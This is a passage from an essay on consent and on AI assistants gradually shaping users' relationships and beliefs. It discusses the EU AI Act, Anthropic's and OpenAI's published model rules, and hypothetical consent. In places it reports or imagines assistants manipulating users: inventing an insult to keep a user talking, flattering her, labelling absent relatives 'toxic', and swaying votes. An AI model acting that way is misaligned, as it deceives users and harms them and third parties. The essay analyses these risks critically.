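If the company drew lots to decide which volunteers went first, those still waiting would also form a comparison group. That comparison ends once everybody has access, so some volunteers would have to agree to wait a year or more. The drawback is that others who would have benefited from the assistant would wait too.

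Monitoring should continue after release because some effects take a long time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a long trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it for over 18 months.

Before release, the company and the reviewer would agree on which results would require stopping the rollout or switching off a feature. For example, they might suspend the memory feature if users' contact with friends fell 5 percent further than the comparison group's. They would need to set the threshold this early because a company with ten million subscribers will find reasons to wait for more data.

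However, frequent checks create false alarms. If a harmless assistant has a 5 percent chance of failing each monthly check, and the checks are independent, the chance that it fails at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Requiring stronger evidence at each check makes false alarms rarer, but real harm then takes longer to detect.

The figures also need interpretation, because the woman who escapes her violent parents and Joan both lower the average for family contact. Crossing a threshold should therefore lead to a pause and an investigation, not an automatic verdict that the assistant is harmful.

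Some changes will be easier for people outside the company to spot. Morrin and colleagues report that when people's beliefs drift during long use of a chatbot, family or coworkers are often the first to notice. A company could give relatives a way to report concerns, but Joan's sister would hardly be neutral, and the company couldn't discuss Joan's conversations with her.

### Bans that consent can't lift

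Some conduct stays forbidden even when everyone involved agrees to it. Levinson and Pozen mention universities that ban sexual relationships between teachers and students, because the difference in power makes a "yes" hard to rely on. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, treats some manipulation by AI in a similar way. It bans a system from the market, and from use, if all of the following are true:

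- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- the aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- someone therefore takes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to

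A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system distorts behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Regulators and courts decide whether a company has broken either rule, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

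If the assistant invented an insult from Joan's sister to keep Joan talking, and the sisters stopped speaking as a result, the ban would probably apply. The harm to the sister would count as well as the harm to Joan.

Joan's actual year is much harder to fit into Article 5. Under the Act's recitals, nobody needs to have intended the harm, but flattery that a system picked up in training is hard to call "purposefully" manipulative. To show that Joan wouldn't otherwise have drawn back from her sister, a regulator would need to know how the year would have gone without the assistant. The article also requires a distorted decision, and Joan may not have made one, since she only called a little less often each month. A court also might not regard a cooler relationship between two adults as significant harm.

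Legislators could widen the ban by dropping the harm requirement, but it might then cover a chatbot that uses some emotional pressure to get a man with chest pains to call an ambulance. People also sometimes want influence that bypasses their reasoning, as when a smoker pays a hypnotist to help him quit. The recitals allow lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, and list the patient's explicit consent among the safeguards. So even this ban sometimes relies on consent to distinguish treatment from manipulation.

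### What developers promise

Some developers have published rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic trains its Claude models using one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It says Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Claude should avoid sycophancy, and shouldn't encourage people to engage with it or rely on it excessively when this isn't in their genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

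Under the document's test for dependence, reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can write it for them unless they have said they want to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

Under the constitution, Claude should not manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. One warning sign is that Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't want to reveal, or that would upset the person if they found out. This is a good test for deliberate tricks but is less useful for gradual drift, because a model has no reason to conceal a shift in Joan's values that it hasn't detected.

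In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI makes a broader public commitment not to allow the use of its models for manipulation, whether targeted or at scale, or "for undermining human autonomy". That version also added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This is probably the most relevant rule for Joan in either document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

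Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a lot, including that a model shouldn't flatter people. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement of what a particular user would endorse. In its section on real-world ties, OpenAI names a specific thing to protect, which makes it easier for outsiders to test. They could give the model a few hundred family quarrels and count how often it nudges the user away from other people. But neither company specifies how much change in its users would count as a failure, or what Joan could claim if one occurred.

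Training can also undermine written rules. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, examined a preference model, which scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. Its developers had trained it specifically to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

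A company's published promise may have some legal force. Solove describes how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to treat broken promises in privacy notices as deceptive trade practices, which made companies take the notices more seriously. The FTC could try the same with promises not to manipulate users. But it would be difficult to prove that a company broke a promise to care about "flourishing", and companies that feared lawsuits might promise less.

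### Whether it is enough that she would have agreed

Anthropic's test depends on what a person would endorse, whether or not she has actually endorsed it. Levinson and Pozen note that lawmakers can also write rules that match the terms people would have accepted under ideal conditions. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent.

In an emergency, surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because they can't ask for consent and nearly everyone in that condition would want the operation. If the patient is awake, the surgeons have to ask, however sure they are of the answer.

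The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used an example about a painting to show that if someone would have agreed to something but never did, that doesn't count as even a weak kind of agreement. On Monday, the painting's owner doesn't know it is valuable and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday she finds out what it is worth. It would be unfair to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that she would have agreed on Monday, because she never gave anyone permission.

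Joan was awake all year, so the company could have asked her instead of predicting her answer. To make a prediction, it would also have to decide whether to use what Joan would think on reflection in January or in December. The company or its model can easily predict the answer that suits the business, and the user can't correct a prediction she never sees.

Hypothetical approval works better as a reason to hold back than as permission. If the company expects that Joan would object on learning how the assistant was influencing her, it should stop, and it doesn't need her permission to stop. If it expects her to approve, it has a reason to ask. Asking every time would be silly for small matters, such as whether to explain a piece of code. A guess that she can easily correct is good enough there, but not for a question as important as how much she owes her family.

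### People who never agreed

Joan's sister never agreed to anything, but she got fewer calls, and the assistant may hold a year of notes about her based only on Joan's side of the quarrel. Her case is a good counterexample to the usual assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it, which Bougiakiotis (2026) disputes in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*. Companies can also infer things nobody told them. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, whose software inferred a teenager's pregnancy from her shopping before her father knew.

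O'Neill considers a similar problem with genetic tests. If one identical twin takes a test, she also learns about the other's genes, and the other may have preferred not to know. O'Neill rejects requiring relatives' consent because it would let them stop people from learning about their own health. By the same reasoning, Joan's sister can't veto Joan's conversations or her change of heart, and people are free to see less of their relatives.

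The sister has a claim to fair treatment. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI declared absent people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship. Under Claude's constitution, the model should consider the interests of people other than its user, though much of the guidance concerns people who take part in the conversation, and the sister doesn't. A developer could train an assistant to point out that it has heard only one account and to avoid diagnosing absent people. The assistant would still need to tell someone whose husband hits her that this is abuse, because that judges the conduct she has described rather than his whole character.

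Effects on the public are harder to see, because they can be large even when the effect on each user is trivial. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different friend, and each friend shifts the person's opinion by 10 points in a random direction. Most of the shifts cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves by about 0.3 points (10 ÷ √1000). If all 1,000 instead consult one assistant that pushes everyone 2 points in the same direction, the average moves by 2 points. If a new law would have failed by 490 votes to 510, an assistant that turned 20 people from "no" to "yes" would reverse the result. The other 980 would have to live under the law even if those 20 had given informed consent to the assistant's influence.

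It is unclear whether assistants are making opinions converge. Morrin and colleagues worry about nearly the opposite, that each user and her chatbot will build a private set of beliefs that nobody else checks. Both could happen at once, since users might come to differ more in what they believe about their own lives while absorbing the same assumptions about what a good life is.

Since no individual can authorize effects on everyone else, a collective decision would have to authorize them. For genetic databases, O'Neill suggests splitting consent into two stages. The public first approves the system and its safeguards, and individuals then make a smaller choice within it. The deCODE genetic database in Iceland worked this way, although critics objected to how the public stage was conducted. For AI assistants, a legislature could limit methods of influence, require companies to publish what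 they learn about their users, and keep any one company from advising nearly everybody. Joan would then choose among assistants that met those conditions. She would still have to trust the institutions that enforced them, and O'Neill insists that people need simple ways to check whether an institution is doing what they agreed to.

A majority can decide how clean the water should be, but it can't consent on Joan's behalf to a company deceiving her. And if most voters already consult an assistant every evening, their approval of it has the same weakness as Joan's approval in December, because the assistant may have helped to produce it. A legislature could reduce this problem by deciding before an assistant is in wide use, giving people who don't use it a real say, and making the permission expire after a few years. These measures wouldn't protect Joan's sister if she lived in a country whose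 legislature had never considered the question.
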